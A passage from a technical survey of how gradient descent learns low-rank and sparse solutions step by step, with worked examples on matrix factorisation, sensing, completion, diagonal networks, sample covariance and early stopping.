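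Singular vectors can stop turning without matching the target's. At $W_1$ in problem B, the top singular vector is stationary at 26.6 degrees, while the target's is at 52.0 degrees. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* shows that this can also happen under full observation, with a counterexample in which every layer has full rank and distinct singular values. The counterexample refutes an earlier proposition that singular vectors must match the target's if they are stationary in every layer.

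### Regression with correlated inputs

Linear regression lies between the other two cases. Suppose the outputs are $W^*x$ and the inputs have mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big\|(W-W^*)\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

which is the full-observation loss for the matrix $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ with target $W^*\Sigma^{1/2}$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ doesn't change the rank, so the best rank-$k$ fit comes from keeping the top $k$ components of $W^*\Sigma^{1/2}$ and then undoing the multiplication. If $p_1,p_2,\dots$ are the left singular vectors of $W^*\Sigma^{1/2}$, the result is

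$$W_k=\sum_{r=1}^{k}p_r\,\big(p_r^\top W^*\big).$$

This is reduced-rank regression. The vectors $p_r$ are the principal directions of the outputs, ordered by variance. Going from rank $k$ to rank $k+1$ adds one output direction and leaves the earlier terms unchanged.

However, those terms are not always singular components of $W_k$. The output directions $p_r$ are orthogonal, but the input vectors $a_r=W^{*\top}p_r$ satisfy only $a_r^\top\Sigma\,a_s=0$. If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, the input vectors are also orthogonal, and adding a rank leaves the existing singular values and vectors unchanged. If the inputs are correlated, the input vectors may not be orthogonal.

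For example, let two inputs have unit variance and correlation 0.5, and let the outputs be $y_1=2x_1$ and $y_2=-x_1+2x_2$. The outputs are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 3. The best rank-1 fit therefore predicts $y_1$ perfectly and ignores $y_2$, and the second term then fills in the second row:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

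$W_1$ and $W_2$ have the same first row, so the prediction of $y_1$ is the same at both stops. But the only nonzero singular value of $W_1$ is 2, whereas those of $W_2$ are 2.56 and 1.56. The top singular vector turns by 38 degrees on the input side and 52 degrees on the output side. A plot of the singular values would therefore show component shift, but measuring the components of $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ would show no shift between the two stops.

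Some unequal weights on matrix entries behave the same way. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) shows that if the weight on entry $(i,j)$ is a product $s_it_j$, rescaling the rows and columns turns the problem into an unweighted one. The weights in problem B don't have this form. If they did, the product of the two diagonal weights would equal the product of the two off-diagonal weights, but the first is ½ and the second is 1.

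Gidel and colleagues assume that the input covariance shares its directions with the input-output covariance. The input vectors $a_r$ can then be chosen orthogonal, so the singular values and vectors do not shift. This assumption holds approximately on the image datasets they checked, so correlated inputs alone should cause little shift there.

Their result that gradient flow visits the reduced-rank solutions in turn also requires that it learn directions in the same order as the best fits add them. Let $c_i$ be the strength of the input-output covariance along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the inputs along it. Starting from equal, small values, gradient flow learns the directions with the largest $c_i$ first. But learning direction $i$ lowers the loss by $c_i^2/(2\lambda_i)$, so the best rank-$k$ fit uses the $k$ directions with the largest $c_i^2/\lambda_i$.

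Gradient flow can learn directions in a different order from the one in which the best low-rank fits add them. If $c=(2,\,1.5)$ and $\lambda=(4,\,1)$, gradient flow learns the first direction first, which lowers the loss by 0.5. The best rank-1 fit uses the second direction, which lowers the loss by 1.125. Gradient flow's intermediate stop is then a saddle but not the best rank-1 fit. The two orders always agree for isotropic inputs and for linear autoencoders, where $c_i=\lambda_i$.

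### General sensing and completion

In the equal-weight calculation, one change of basis diagonalises the equations for all rows at once. With general weights, including the zero weights that represent hidden entries, each row has its own weighted system of equations, and usually no single basis diagonalises them all. Srebro and Jaakkola conclude that an optimal rank-$k$ factorisation can't always be extended to an optimal one of rank $k+1$. Building a fit from successive rank-1 fits, as some earlier methods did, is therefore no longer optimal.

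The best fit of a given rank can also be hard to find. In one of Srebro and Jaakkola's examples, the target has rows $(1,\,1.1)$ and $(1,\,-1)$. With equal weights, the rank-1 loss has a single minimum. As the weight on the diagonal entries increases, a second local minimum with a higher loss appears. Finding the best fit with general weights or missing entries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

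*Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) points out that for some weights and ranks no best fit exists. A simple case is a 2×2 matrix with its first diagonal entry hidden, the other diagonal entry equal to 0 and both off-diagonal entries equal to 1. The rank-1 matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}t&1\\1&1/t\end{pmatrix}$$

misses only the visible 0, by $1/t$. Increasing $t$ always improves the fit, but no finite $t$ makes it perfect.

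On such data, a phase of GLRL may therefore end at a poor local minimum for its rank, which later phases can improve on by changing the components that produced it. These problems diminish when there are enough random measurements to make the data nearly isotropic. With very few measurements, as in the 50×50 sensing experiment of Gissin and colleagues, all the active singular values can change in every new phase.

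### Greedy methods that keep their old directions

In the two older greedy methods from the previous section, the old directions can't move freely. *Orthogonal Rank-One Matrix Pursuit for Low Rank Matrix Completion* (2014) introduced Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit (R1MP), which refits only the coefficients of its rank-1 matrices. A variant that needs less computation, which *Learning of Generalized Low-Rank Models* (2016) also describes, adjusts only two numbers, one scaling the entire current estimate and one scaling the new matrix. Greedy Efficient Component Optimization (GECO) can also rotate its components, but only within the space they already span.

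On target A, both methods find the same matrices as GLRL. On target B, they fix their first direction at 22.5 degrees and can't turn it to 26.6 while they have only one component. With two components, GLRL and GECO both fit B exactly. GECO can do this because two independent directions span the whole plane. R1MP still has a loss of 0.36, down from 17.4 at the start, and needs a third rank-1 matrix to fit B, even though B has rank 2.

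Fixed directions can also give wrong predictions for hidden entries. Take a 3×3 matrix of ones and hide its first diagonal entry. This is a rank-1 problem, but the hidden entry counts as zero in the first gradient, so the leading direction is about $(0.73,1,1)$ instead of $(1,1,1)$. The three methods then proceed differently:

- GLRL turns its column to $(1,1,1)$ during the first phase, fills in the hidden 1 correctly and stops.
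- R1MP keeps $(0.73,1,1)$ and adds a second direction to correct it. It then fits every visible entry perfectly but predicts about 0.50 for the hidden one.
- GECO can also fit every visible entry after two steps, but its loss then doesn't depend on the hidden entry, which could take any value.

GLRL had a similar advantage over R1MP in Li and colleagues' 20×20 matrix completion test. R1MP and nuclear norm minimisation (minimising the sum of the singular values) both had difficulty recovering the matrix. Gradient descent from a starting matrix of norm 0.01 did better than either, and most of its ten random starts gave similar results.

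R1MP and GLRL differ mainly in what they refit, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether moving the old directions helps. The comparison covers only one kind of synthetic matrix and leaves out GECO, so it can't show whether rotation within the chosen directions would have been enough. GLRL may need more computation, because each phase is a full run of gradient descent, whereas R1MP solves a small least-squares problem.

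When a method learns one component at a time, errors in earlier components can also carry over to later ones. *One Rank at a Time* (2025) finds that in low-rank linear regression these errors compound multiplicatively, by factors that depend on the gaps between singular values. When all components are trained together, gradient descent can still correct the early ones.

### Weights that return to zero in diagonal networks

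When a diagonal network starts using a feature correlated with those it already uses, the earlier weights must adjust, and some may return to zero, even though the network has no singular vectors to rotate.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* gives an example with two features and true weights $(-0.2,\,2)$. The matrix $X^\top X$ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1 and off-diagonal entries 0.2. (The paper prints −0.2 instead of 0.1, but no real data could produce that matrix, and 0.1 gives the published saddles.) The first feature's true weight is negative, but its learned weight is positive at first because the feature is correlated with the second and stands in for it.

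The next table shows the network's path in the limit of vanishing initialisation, with time in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The last two columns give each feature's accumulated negative gradient at the end of the interval.

| Time | First weight | Second weight | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 to 13.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | 0 | 1.6 | −1 | 1 |
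| After 46.7 | −0.2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

When the second feature joins at time 13.3, the best fit using both features is already $(-0.2,\,2)$, but the network can't jump there. A weight can be positive only while its total is 1 and negative only while its total is −1. The total changes continuously, so the first weight must stay at zero while its total falls from 1 to −1 before it can turn negative. At each jump, the network therefore moves to the best fit that the current totals allow.

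The wait occurs because small weights grow multiplicatively. Training follows the same path if each feature weight is written as $\tfrac12(w_+^2-w_-^2)$, with $w_+$ and $w_-$ both starting at $\alpha$. Gradient flow keeps the product $w_+w_-$ constant, so while $w_+$ is large, $w_-$ is far below its starting value. $w_-$ has to grow back before the feature weight can become negative.

This detour distinguishes gradient flow from orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that refits all its active weights whenever it adds a feature. If that method selected features by their current gradient, it would go directly from $(0.2,\,0)$ to $(-0.2,\,2)$ in this example.

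A weight can also drop to zero and later return with the same sign. The paper includes a three-feature problem with true weights $(1,\,9,\,10)$ in which two features become active at the same moment. Its selection rule gives the stops $(3,0,0)$, $(0,10,0)$ and $(1,9,10)$. The first weight goes from 3 to 0 and then to 1, while the second overshoots to 10 before settling at 9.

Weights can return to zero even when the features are uncorrelated in the population. In one of the paper's simulations, the seven features were independent with equal variance, but there were only five samples, so the features were correlated within the sample. One weight became active and later returned to zero. Another simulation had six samples and six features, and only one feature had a non-zero true weight. Several weights returned to zero at the same time before training reached the solution with only that feature's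 weight non-zero.

The paper also gives conditions under which no weight returns to zero. Suppose the true vector $\beta^*$ has $r$ non-zero weights and the data satisfy a restricted isometry condition, meaning that for any set of up to $2r$ features, the eigenvalues of the uncentred sample covariance matrix lie within $\delta$ of 1, with $\delta<\sqrt2-1$. This requires the features in each set to be nearly uncorrelated and have nearly unit variance. If $5\delta\|\beta^*\|$ is also less than half the smallest gap between successive weights in order of size, counting the gap from the smallest non-zero weight to zero, the network learns the weights one at a time from largest to smallest. Each active weight stays within $5\delta\|\beta^*\|$ of its true value, so it may still move a little when another joins.

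These conditions are strict. For true weights 3, 2 and 1, the smallest gap is 1 and the norm is 3.74, so $\delta$ must be below 0.027. The result guarantees orderly learning for nearly isotropic data, but it doesn't show that weights will return to zero whenever $\delta$ is larger.

*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* proves that, in its diagonal tensor model, a learned pair persists through all later phases. Adding factors to a product therefore doesn't necessarily make old components less stable.

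## How much data keeps the components apart?

Learning a new component doesn't disturb the old ones when the data give equal weight to errors in every direction. A finite random sample meets this condition only approximately, and the fewer samples there are, the more the components interfere with one another.

### The spread of a sample covariance

Take a regression with $d$ independent inputs of mean zero and unit variance. The population covariance is the identity matrix, so with unlimited data every direction counts the same. Training uses the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_k x_kx_k^\top$ instead. Its eigenvalues are the weights that the loss puts on errors along its eigenvectors. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, they spread over roughly

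$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

The table shows this range for $d=100$. Its last column gives the angle between the first gradient and $v$, the input vector of a target with a single component. This gradient points along $\hat\Sigma v$, which is roughly $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector of length $\sqrt{d/n}$.

| Samples | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Tilt of the first gradient |
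|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 6° |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 18° |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 27° |
| 200 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 35° |
| 100 | near 0 | 4.00 | 45° |
| 50 | 0 (in 50 directions) | 5.83 | 55° |

With 400 samples, an error in the direction that affects the training loss most adds nine times as much to it as an equal error in the direction that affects it least. With fewer than 100 samples, errors in some directions don't change the training loss at all, so infinitely many solutions fit the data.

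These are the extremes, but along any one direction chosen in advance, the weight typically deviates from 1 by only about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 7% at 400 samples. A small sample therefore rarely swaps two components of clearly different strength. It affects their directions more, because small correlations with 99 other directions add up to a tilt of 27 degrees. If the target has only one component and $n\ge d$, training corrects the tilt as it fits the data. If the target has several, the first component also picks up part of the others and has to change when the model learns them.

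Guarantees of orderly learning can require far more data than this. For true weights of 3, 2 and 1, the result on diagonal networks in the previous section requires the eigenvalues of the covariance of any six features to be within 0.027 of 1. By the formula above, meeting that limit takes more than 30,000 samples even for one fixed set of six features.

### The restricted isometry property

In matrix sensing with fewer measurements than entries, some nonzero matrices give a measurement of exactly zero every time. The data can't be isotropic for all matrices, but they can be nearly isotropic for those of low rank. The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property at rank $r$ with error $\delta$ if

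$$(1-\delta)\|Z\|_F^2 \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\langle A_i,Z\rangle^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|Z\|_F^2$$

for every matrix $Z$ of rank at most $r$. With $\delta=0$, the loss would measure the size of every low-rank error exactly.

For $d\times d$ matrices and Gaussian measurements, the property holds with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $dr/\delta^2$. With $d=50$ and $r=5$, that is 1,000 times the constant for $\delta=0.5$ and 25,000 times the constant for $\delta=0.1$. The matrix has only 2,500 entries, so a strict tolerance can require more random measurements than there are entries. The requirement is this large because the property must hold for all low-rank matrices at once. For one fixed $Z$, 1,000 measurements give its squared size to within about 4.5%.

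Sensing affects learning through the gradient. If $Z$ is the error still to be fitted, the negative gradient is $Z$ under full observation and $\frac1m\sum_i\langle A_i,Z\rangle A_i$ under sensing. Both Jin and colleagues and *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) use the fact that the largest singular value of the difference is at most $\delta$ times the sum of the singular values of $Z$. For targets 2 and 1, each initial growth rate is therefore off by at most $3\delta$, so the two rates stay apart if $\delta$ is below 1/6. The bound tightens as training reduces the error.

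### Gradient descent near the best fit of each rank

The restricted isometry property is the main condition in the proof by Jin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that gradient descent learns solutions of increasing rank. Their target is a symmetric matrix of rank $r_*$ with distinct positive eigenvalues $\mu_1>\dots>\mu_{r_*}$. Let $\kappa$ be $\mu_1$ divided by the smallest gap between successive eigenvalues, counting the gap from the last one to zero. They make three assumptions:

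- The restricted isometry property holds at rank $2r_*+1$ with $\delta\le10^{-12}\,\kappa^{-4.5}/r_*$.
- The starting factor is $\alpha\bar U$, where $\bar U$ has a share in all the leading directions of the target. A random Gaussian matrix meets this condition with high probability.
- The step size is at most $10^{-4}\,\delta/\mu_1$.

Let $Z_s$ be the matrix of rank at most $s$ that best fits the measurements. Under these assumptions $Z_s$ is unique, which is not guaranteed for general data. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for small enough $\alpha$, there are successive times $T_1<T_2<\dots$ at which

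$$\|W(T_s)-Z_s\|_F\le C\,\alpha^{1/(M\kappa^2)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the individual weights, $M$ is a universal constant, and $C$ depends on the target and on the shape of the initialisation. Up to time $T_s$, the next singular value stays negligible as $\alpha$ shrinks.

The initialisation determines how close training comes to each $Z_s$, and the data determine where $Z_s$ lies, which is within $160\,\delta\kappa\sqrt{r_*}\,\mu_1$ of the sum of the target's top $s$ components. Each sum adds one component to the previous sum, so the amount by which already learned components must change between one $Z_s$ and the next shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. A smaller initialisation does not reduce this amount.

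The proof follows the weights through several stages. At first the model performs power iteration on the measured gradient, whose leading eigenvectors are close to the true ones. The part of the weights in the $s$ leading directions then outgrows the rest. It grows at a rate of at least $0.5\mu_s+0.5\mu_{s+1}$, while everything else grows at a rate of at most $0.4\mu_s+0.6\mu_{s+1}$. For $\mu_s=2$ and $\mu_{s+1}=1$, these rates are 1.5 and 1.4, compared with 2 and 1 under full observation. The guaranteed lead is small, but it compounds. Once the leading part is large, its error falls to an amount proportional to $\delta$. Near $Z_s$, the rank-$s$ loss is well-behaved enough for gradient descent to shrink the remaining distance exponentially before the next component has grown.

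The theorem's conditions are far too strict for practical calculations. The gaps between the eigenvalues add up to $\mu_1$, so $\kappa$ is at least $r_*$. For rank 5, $\delta$ must then be below $1.5\times10^{-16}$, and a 50×50 matrix would need about $10^{34}$ Gaussian measurements. The exponent on $\alpha$ is at most $1/(25M)$, so cutting the distance tenfold could require an initialisation at least $10^{25M}$ times smaller. The theorem still shows that partial data do not by themselves destroy the sequence.

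Jin and colleagues saw the same behaviour in experiments with ordinary values. They used a 50×50 target of rank 5, Gaussian measurements, initial weights with standard deviations from 1 down to 0.001, and a step size of 0.005. With 1,000 measurements and small initial weights, gradient descent came close to the target's top component, stayed there for a long time, then moved on to the sum of the top two, and so on up to rank 5. With large initial weights, it did not follow this sequence. At the smallest scale, they compared runs with 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 measurements, and the points where gradient descent paused were closer to the true partial sums when there were more measurements. A symmetric 50×50 matrix has 1,275 free entries, so more than one such matrix could fit the data only in the runs with 1,000 measurements.

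A rough estimate suggests why 1,000 measurements were enough. For a target drawn as in that experiment, the eigenvalues typically run from about 76 down to 28. The random part of the first gradient has eigenvalues up to about 37, more than the weakest true component. But the random part shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so it has fallen to about 9 by the time the model has fitted the four strongest components. The weakest component then stands out clearly, provided that the start is small enough for the random directions not to have grown in the meantime.

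### Runs with very few samples

In their appendix, Gissin and colleagues go further below the theory's data requirements. They used two dataset sizes in the 50×50 sensing runs described earlier. The deeper models learned in phases on both, though the components shifted more on the smaller one. They say only that both sizes were below the number of parameters, so we can't tell from the plots at what ratio of measurements to parameters the shift begins.

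Gissin and colleagues' comparison with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm, is a harsher test. They gave a five-layer diagonal network 1,000 features and only 80 equations, and recorded which features it picked up first. Over 100 trials, the first few features agreed closely, on average, with those the greedy algorithm chose. The agreement weakened as the number of features grew, which they attribute to the finite initialisation and step size.

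Phases also appeared in classification with 200 examples and 100 features, four of which determined the labels. The formula for regression gives eigenvalues from about 0.09 to 2.91 for such a sample covariance. One-layer models ended near the classifier with the widest margin, which was not sparse. Deeper models learned features one at a time and ended close to the sparse vector that determined the labels. Smaller initialisation brought them closer to it.

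More data do not always make the loss isotropic. Gissin and colleagues also trained quadratic networks, which add up the squares of linear functions of the input. Such a network amounts to a two-layer symmetric model that measures a matrix with $A_i=x_ix_i^\top$. For Gaussian inputs and an error matrix $\Delta$, the average squared loss is proportional to

$$2\|\Delta\|_F^2+(\operatorname{tr}\Delta)^2.$$

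The second term puts extra weight on the sum of the eigenvalues at any sample size. It couples the components, and in the experiments they rose together. On a small dataset, the network also reached a solution of higher rank than necessary. Adding a trainable constant to the output absorbed most of the second term. The components then rose one by one, and the network reached the low-rank solution on the small dataset.

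### Single entries and connected patterns

Matrix completion can't satisfy the restricted isometry property. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden has rank 1, yet all its measurements are zero, which forces $\delta$ to be at least 1. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, point out that the property fails even for a 2×2 matrix that gradient descent completes correctly. A description of the data therefore needs to include the positions of the visible entries as well as their number.

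Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, describe the positions by a graph with one node for each row and each column. Every visible entry links its row to its column. The pattern is connected if a path of such links joins any two visible entries. One of their disconnected examples is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?&3\\ ?&5&?\\ 3&?&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

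The corner entries link rows 1 and 3 with columns 1 and 3, while the 5 shares no row or column with them.

In a two-layer model, entry $(i,j)$ is the product of row $i$ of one factor and column $j$ of the other. Training on the corners doesn't change the weights that produce the 5, so the two groups evolve as separate systems. The model first learned the corners, which form a block with singular value 10, and then the 5. The phases were clearly separate, and the visible values already learned did not change. But the model ended at rank 2, although infinitely many rank-1 matrices fit the visible entries, because nothing made the two groups share a direction. Low interference therefore does not show that the model has found the simplest explanation of the data.

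Connected patterns gave different results. Bai and colleagues hid one entry of a 4×4 matrix that had rank 3 for one particular value of that entry. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-8}$, the loss fell in steps, and the matrix at each plateau was close to the best fit of its rank. With large initial weights, the model almost always ended at rank 4. In tests of all patterns for a 3×3 matrix, the model found the lowest possible rank whenever the pattern was connected. In a 10×10 test with rank-1 targets and 19 visible entries, two connected patterns gave much smaller errors than a disconnected one. Nineteen is the smallest number of entries that can connect all ten rows and ten columns, and also the number of values needed to specify a rank-1 matrix of this size.

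These matrices are tiny, and Bai and colleagues do not prove that a connected pattern leads training to the best fit at each rank. They do prove that training leaves a suitable saddle by adding one rank, whether or not the pattern is connected. For large random samples, connectivity is seldom the limiting factor. If 500 entries of a 100×100 matrix are visible, about one row or column is empty on average. With 2,000, the chance of a disconnected pattern or an empty row or column is negligible.

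With three or more layers, the visible pattern matters less. Every entry of the product depends on all the weights of the middle layers, so fitting one group also changes the other. Shin and Yun prove that random Gaussian initial weights produce this coupling with probability 1 for any pattern. The coupling is absent if every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity.

Their solution for a special family of starts shows how large the effect is. Suppose only the two diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are visible, both equal 1, and every layer starts with $a$ on the diagonal and $a/10$ elsewhere. A two-layer model ends with singular values 1.20 and 0.80 for any $a$. With three layers, the second singular value ends at about 0.045 for $a=0.1$ and 0.0001 for $a=0.01$. The three-layer model uses essentially one component and the two-layer model uses two, so the same data can produce different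 numbers of learning phases at different depths.

Shin and Yun also tested what happens when data arrive late. They trained models on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 100×100 matrix, then added 1,000 entries and continued training. Two-layer models kept a higher rank than those trained on all 3,000 entries from the start, whereas deeper models were hardly affected. Shin and Yun's general explanation fits this result. After the first stage the weights are large and the remaining loss is small, so the model enters the lazy regime and makes only small corrections. Their formal theory fits less well because it assumes that training begins with a disconnected pattern, and 2,000 random entries of a matrix this size are practically always connected. An earlier experiment found that greater depth made the problem worse, but Shin and Yun note that it stopped after a fixed number of steps, whereas they trained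 each model until the loss was low.

### Label noise and early stopping

Sampling error and label noise both put random directions into the gradient, but only the first kind fades as the model fits the data. In the regression with weights 3, 2 and 1, let the labels contain noise of standard deviation $s$. A feature with no true effect then has a chance gradient of typical size

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2+2^2+1^2+s^2}{n}}$$

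at the start. With $s=1$, 100 features and 400 samples, this is 0.19, and the largest of the 97 chance gradients is about 0.53. After the model has learned the three true weights, the typical size falls to 0.05 and the largest to about 0.14. Without label noise it would fall to zero and training would end there. With noise, the irrelevant features keep growing.

In the vanishing-initialisation limit of a two-layer diagonal network, with time in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the three true features become active at about times 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The accumulated chance gradients reach the threshold only at about time 6. Stopping training between times 1 and 6 therefore gives the right three features.

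In a matrix, noise creates many spurious components. Suppose a 100×100 matrix has singular values 2 and 1, and each reading of an entry has an independent error of standard deviation 0.1. Averaging $n$ readings of every entry leaves a noise matrix whose singular values range from about 0 to $2/\sqrt n$. The next table applies standard formulas for large random matrices and the logistic curve to an aligned two-layer model whose end-to-end matrix starts at $10^{-8}$.

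| Readings per entry | Largest spurious value | Weaker true value, as fitted | Tilt of its vectors | True one half-way | Spurious one half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | lost in the noise | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 30° | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 11° | 8.9 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 6° | 9.1 | 42 |

Stopping early works when the true singular values are well above the largest spurious one. With a single reading per entry, the weaker component has no phase of its own, and no stopping time can recover it. The gap is narrow with four readings and wide with 25 or more. The spurious values lie close together, so they rise at overlapping times.

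The initial value must also be small. With 25 readings and an initial value of $10^{-8}$, the largest spurious component has reached only 0.00003 when the weaker true component reaches 90% of its final size. With an initial value of 0.01, it has reached 0.10 by that point, a quarter of its final size, and many other spurious components are nearly as large. This fits the denoising runs of Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, in which stopping early helped when the initial weights were small but not when they were moderate. In practice the true components are unknown, but training can be stopped when the error on held-out data starts to rise, which happens as the spurious components grow.

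Early stopping does not correct the tilt of the true components. With four readings, the weaker component's vectors are still 30 degrees off at the best stopping time, and only more or cleaner data will reduce that angle.

Other training methods change how much the stopping time matters. Limiting the model to the true rank leaves no room for spurious components. *Convexity in Disguise* (2026) analyses gradient descent that starts close to a solution of that rank. Given the restricted isometry property, its theorem needs a further condition on sample size only if the labels are noisy. For an $n\times q$ matrix of rank $r$, that condition is within logarithmic factors of the theoretical minimum of about $r\max(n,q)$ measurements. *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2025) keeps the surplus rank but rescales the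 gradient. It proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step while the gradient is large and is already near the best achievable level once the gradient is small. Neither result covers plain gradient descent from a tiny start with surplus rank, where the stopping time must still be chosen.

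## When does gradient descent end at a sparse or low-rank solution?

Gradient descent ends near low rank if some low-rank matrix fits the data, training reaches it, and the waiting components are still tiny at that moment. A small start makes this likely. It does not guarantee that the result is the simplest fit or the correct one, so three questions need separate answers:

- Does training stop at low rank?
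- Is that the lowest rank that fits the data?
- Is the result the matrix that produced the data?

"Low rank" is always approximate here. In a balanced linear network, each singular value changes at a speed proportional to a power of its own size, so a nonzero singular value never reaches zero in finite time. Cohen and Razin use this to prove that the determinant of a square end-to-end matrix never changes sign. A network that starts with full rank therefore keeps it throughout training, although some singular values can become negligibly small.

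For gradient descent to end at a low-rank solution, the remaining singular values must be negligible at the end of training. If the target is a low-rank matrix plus a small full-rank disturbance, and the data determine every entry, training passes close to a low-rank matrix and then fits the disturbance, as it does with noisy data. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies this case for gradient descent from a finite initialisation, and gives a step size below which the matrix stays close to low rank for a positive length of time. With fewer measurements than entries, training can end at a low-rank solution without early stopping, because the loss can reach zero there.

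### Why leakage matters more than component shift

Component shift does not change how many components the model uses, and it can keep that number low. For example, on a 3×3 matrix of ones with one corner entry hidden, GLRL rotated its single column until it fitted every observed entry, while a method with fixed directions needed a second component.

Leakage adds components to the solution. This does little harm under full observation, because training later brings every component to its own target. When many solutions fit the data, however, training stops as soon as it reaches one of them, and any components that leakage has added by then remain in the solution.

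A single equation with two unknown feature weights shows the effect:

$$\beta_1+0.9\,\beta_2=1.$$

In a two-layer diagonal network, each feature weight is $\tfrac12(w_+^2-w_-^2)$, and all the $w$'s start at $\alpha$. Gradient flow multiplies each feature's $w_+$ by some factor and divides its $w_-$ by the same factor. The two feature weights are then $\beta_1=\alpha^2\sinh\theta$ and $\beta_2=\alpha^2\sinh(0.9\,\theta)$, where $\theta$ grows until the equation holds.

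| Start of each weight, $\alpha$ | Final $\beta_1$ | Final $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.396 |
| 0.001 | 0.823 | 0.197 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.949 | 0.056 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.997 | 0.004 |

The network fits the equation perfectly in every row, but only the smallest initialisations give a nearly sparse solution. Depth makes the solution sparser, just as it reduced leakage in earlier sections. A three-layer network whose feature weights start at $10^{-6}$ ends with $\beta_2\approx0.0008$, compared with 0.197 for the two-layer network with the same starting product.

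### What a diagonal network minimises

For two-layer diagonal networks, theory gives the end point exactly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* builds on an earlier result that, among all weights that fit the data, gradient flow ends at the ones with the smallest value of

$$\phi_\alpha(\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(\beta_i\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}-\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\alpha^4}+\alpha^2\Big).$$

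For large $\alpha$ this is close to $\sum_i\beta_i^2/(4\alpha^2)$, so training ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the weight over both features as in the first row of the table. For small $\alpha$ it behaves like $\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i|\beta_i|$, so the end point approaches the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. That fit is unique if the data are in general position, as continuous random data are with probability 1.

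The accumulated gradients from the earlier examples give a short proof for the limit of vanishing initialisation. Let $s$ be the vector of accumulated negative gradients at the end of training, in units where the threshold is 1, and $\beta^\circ$ the final weights. Every entry of $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and where a weight is nonzero, the entry equals its sign. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so $s$ is one too, and $s\cdot\beta$ has the same value for every $\beta$ that fits the data. For any such $\beta$,

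$$\|\beta\|_1\;\ge\;s\cdot\beta\;=\;s\cdot\beta^\circ\;=\;\|\beta^\circ\|_1.$$

The proof uses only the final totals, so weights can overshoot, return to zero or change sign during training without affecting the result. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe the same limit for networks that multiply several weights per feature, so extra layers bring the end point closer to the $\ell_1$ minimiser without changing the limit.

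### When the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is also the sparsest

The fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm does not always use the fewest features. Suppose that three feature weights must satisfy $0.4a+b=1$ and $0.4a+c=1$. Feature $a$ alone can satisfy both equations with a weight of 2.5, but the network ends at $a=0$ and $b=c=1$, where the norm is 2. If the coefficient of $a$ is 0.6 instead, a weight of 1.67 is enough, and the network uses $a$ alone. Changing a feature's units can therefore change how many features the network uses.

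The null space property gives the exact condition. As Chou and colleagues explain, minimising the $\ell_1$ norm recovers every vector with at most $k$ nonzero weights if and only if

$$\|z_S\|_1<\|z_{S^c}\|_1$$

for every nonzero change $z$ that leaves all the measurements unaltered and every set $S$ of at most $k$ features. Here $z_S$ is the part of $z$ on those features and $z_{S^c}$ the rest. No small group of features may carry half or more of an invisible change. In the example, the invisible changes are multiples of $(1,-0.4,-0.4)$, and feature $a$ carries more than half.

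In the single-equation problem, the invisible changes are multiples of $(0.9,-1)$. The condition holds when the true weight is on the first feature and fails when it is on the second. If the true solution is $(0,\,1.11)$, the network still moves towards $(1,0)$, which is as sparse as any solution but puts the weight on the wrong feature.

A sufficient condition for recovery that is easier to interpret is restricted isometry, which holds here if, for every set of $2k$ features, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie within $\delta<1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ of 1. By the rough eigenvalue formula from the previous section, one fixed set of six features needs only about 65 samples to meet this limit, compared with more than 30,000 for the guarantee of orderly learning with true weights of 3, 2 and 1. Covering all sets at once takes more samples in both cases. Over a wide range of sample sizes,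 the weights may shift a great deal during training and still end at the true sparse vector.

### The nuclear norm conjecture

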